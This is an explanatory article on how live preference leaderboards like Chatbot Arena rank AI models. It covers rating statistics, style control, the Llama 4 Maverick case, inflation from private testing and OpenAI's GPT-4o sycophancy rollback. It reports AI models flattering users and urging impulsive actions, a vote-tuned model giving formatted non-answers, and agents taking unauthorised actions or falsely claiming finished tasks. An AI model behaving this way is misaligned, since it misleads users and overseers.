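P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

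A model that leads the leaderboard by 10 points would win only about 51 of every 100 votes against the runner-up. When a model faces opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√n points after n votes. The 95% margin of error is about ±22 points with 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model, and about ±12 points with 3,000.

Arena also filters and reweights the votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena removes about 10% of votes because their prompts are too repetitive, and up to 4% because the user tried to find out which model was answering. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Arena gives less weight to battles between models that appear often, which keeps those battles from dominating the ratings but widens the margins of error.

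Ratings of retired models are less reliable because users' questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model retired before then has few votes on such prompts, so its rating can't reflect how it would do on them. In a simulation with invented win rates, Singh and colleagues retired one of four models halfway through a shift in the type of task. The final ranking of the four was completely different from the ranking when none was retired.

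### Style control

People, like LLM judges, often prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction for length and markdown in *Does style matter?* (2024). Users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the correction changed the ranking.

The correction adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × difference in style)

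Each feature, such as length, has its own γ, and the software estimates all the γs and βs together from the votes. The corrected ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Suppose model A leads model B by 60 points, but its answers are longer, and the extra length accounts for an estimated 30 of those points. The style-controlled gap is then 30 points, and A's expected win rate falls from 59% to 54%.

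Other features can go into the same formula. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, adjusts for loading time as well as length and markdown. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. Users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had just been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias.

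Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control can remove some real quality along with the bias. Arena acknowledges that its control for tone may have this problem, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

Style control also can't remove a preference for something it doesn't measure. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Style control can adjust for length, but it doesn't correct the votes for answers with factual errors.

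### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. This confused users, who didn't find it better than lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users, as 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* later recounted.

The leaderboard's operators confirmed this in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. They wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, labelled "Experimental", was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had interpreted the rules differently than the operators intended. The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the site and promised to tighten the rules.

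Surge AI reports that when someone asked a leaderboard version of Maverick for the time, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but never answered the question. The company also checked 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate it would expect if the votes were random. But Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that a free public site does it badly.

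The votes for Maverick may have accurately recorded what users liked, but they didn't show how much users would like the released model, because users had voted on a different one.

### How picking the best score inflates it

Meta also tested many other versions before the launch. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script that started about 5,900 battles and asked each model who had trained it. They identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Developers could see the private scores and decide which version to release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

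Entering several models and publishing only the best score is best-of-n applied to whole models instead of answers. Luck alone can raise the winner's score. Suppose a developer enters five identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200, and they score 1194, 1203, 1197, 1211 and 1195. The average is 1200, but the developer publishes 1211.

If ten identical copies of a model are scored with normally distributed errors, the best score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The table gives this average inflation for different numbers of copies.

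| Copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

With 3,000 votes each, even 50 copies add only 14 points, which would raise the expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%. Near the top of the leaderboard, that can move a model up several places.

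The audit became known for a much larger figure, a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. The main text of a revised version gives about 50 points from 20 variants, although one of its summaries still has the old number. Both gains are large because the simulated variants really differ in quality. For the best of ten to score 100 points above average, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. The best and worst of the ten would then typically be 200 points apart, which is a lot for versions of the same model.

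If the variants do differ, most of the winner's lead is real. Suppose a developer tests 50 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, with 3,000 votes for each. The highest score will be about 47 points above the average variant's rating. The variance of the true ratings is 400 and the variance of the noise is about 40, so by the formula for noisy scores given earlier, 400/440 of the lead, or about 43 points, reflects a real difference in what users like, and the other 4 or so are luck. If rivals can test only one version, most of the lead is better described as an unfair advantage than as bias, which is what Singh and colleagues call all of it.

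Even the real part of the lead may be an improvement only in winning votes. The highest-rated of 50 variants may be the most accurate or the most flattering.

### The experiments on the live site

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising. The result is better evidence that a gap of a few places on the leaderboard means little than that the ratings are wrong.

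They then entered two different release candidates for Aya Vision 32B that had done about equally well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Based on the published margins, the 38-point difference has a margin of error of about ±34, so at least some of it is probably real. Private testing lets a developer learn which candidate Arena's users prefer, which other developers have to guess.

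### The operators' reply and the new rules

The operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest score. Willison objected that developers can still test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest, while the other scores stay hidden.

In a longer response, Arena pointed out that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated variants arbitrarily. Arena estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, slightly below the 14 in the table, and argued that votes cast after release soon remove it. If the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones would halve the inflation and 27,000 would reduce it by 90%. Arena also said that any developer could test several variants, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues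 had found no private tests by academic labs. They took this as a sign that only some developers knew about the option.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. Arena lists only publicly available models, apart from early releases that must become available within two weeks. One rule directly addresses the Maverick case by requiring the developer of an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if the two differ.

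The rules on private testing have changed less. Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. It also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, perhaps three at a time.

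LMArena began selling evaluations in September 2025. Its intended customers included AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with some of the companies it ranks. Outsiders can use the published ranking code and partial vote data to check some of its calculations, but they can't check the private tests.

### Training on Arena's data

Private testing also gives developers data. Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developer to help improve the model, and a developer that serves its own model can record every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

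To find out how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy had the same amount of training, but with a different share of examples from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rates are against Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has a fixed set of 500 prompts and no human votes, so the gain may not carry over to the live leaderboard. A multiple-choice test like MMLU can't measure whether the extra training improved conversation, so the flat MMLU scores don't prove that the gain was worthless.

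Fresh prompts offer only limited protection against this kind of training. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Even when a prompt is completely new, the people voting on it have the same tastes as the previous month's voters.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A test on live users failed for this reason at OpenAI in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes responses that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

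The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was an extra training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

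Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model, and the results were positive. OpenAI's automated evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

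Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't report sycophancy as such, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

Although the users in the A/B test were new, their approval was not an independent measure, because training had already rewarded the same kind of approval. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that don't, whether or not the answers are right. If training raises the share of agreeable answers from 50% to 90% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the approval rate rises from 65% to 69%. With 100,000 ratings for each version, the margin of error on that increase is about ±0.4 points. The test would be strong evidence that users approve more often,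 but it would not measure whether they got better answers.

OpenAI's case can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up reward. The company changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures from the A/B test. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates first. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate reaction because someone who follows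 bad advice may later discover the mistake. But if OpenAI also trains on long-term satisfaction, it will need another measure to check the result.

### What live votes measure well

Live votes are good evidence of which answer people prefer on first reading. Few other measures cover so many real requests in so many languages from people who know what they wanted to ask. Votes are most useful for judging qualities such as tone and clarity. Someone who asked for a wedding toast, for example, knows better than a hired grader which one they would rather give.

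Votes can reveal failures that a developer's own tests missed, such as refusing harmless requests or replying in the wrong language, because users notice these at once. Users are much less likely to notice a wrong drug dose or a faulty proof, and on Arena they vote before they have had a chance to act on the answer.

Separate rankings for different kinds of prompt make the votes more informative. In November 2025, Arena introduced a leaderboard for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, along with eight for occupational fields such as medicine and law. These leaderboards distinguish the leading models more clearly, but the people voting on difficult medical questions may not be doctors.

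Arena has also started measuring what happens after the answer. In June 2026, it opened a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or have to repeat a request. In October, it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. An agent can't raise its score on these measures just by writing a pleasant reply, although a user may still download a bad file.

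Choosing what to count is difficult here too. One of Arena's original signals measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command. It used only sessions where something went wrong, so an agent that never made a mistake got no credit. In October 2026, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command and used an LLM judge to decide what counts as a failure.
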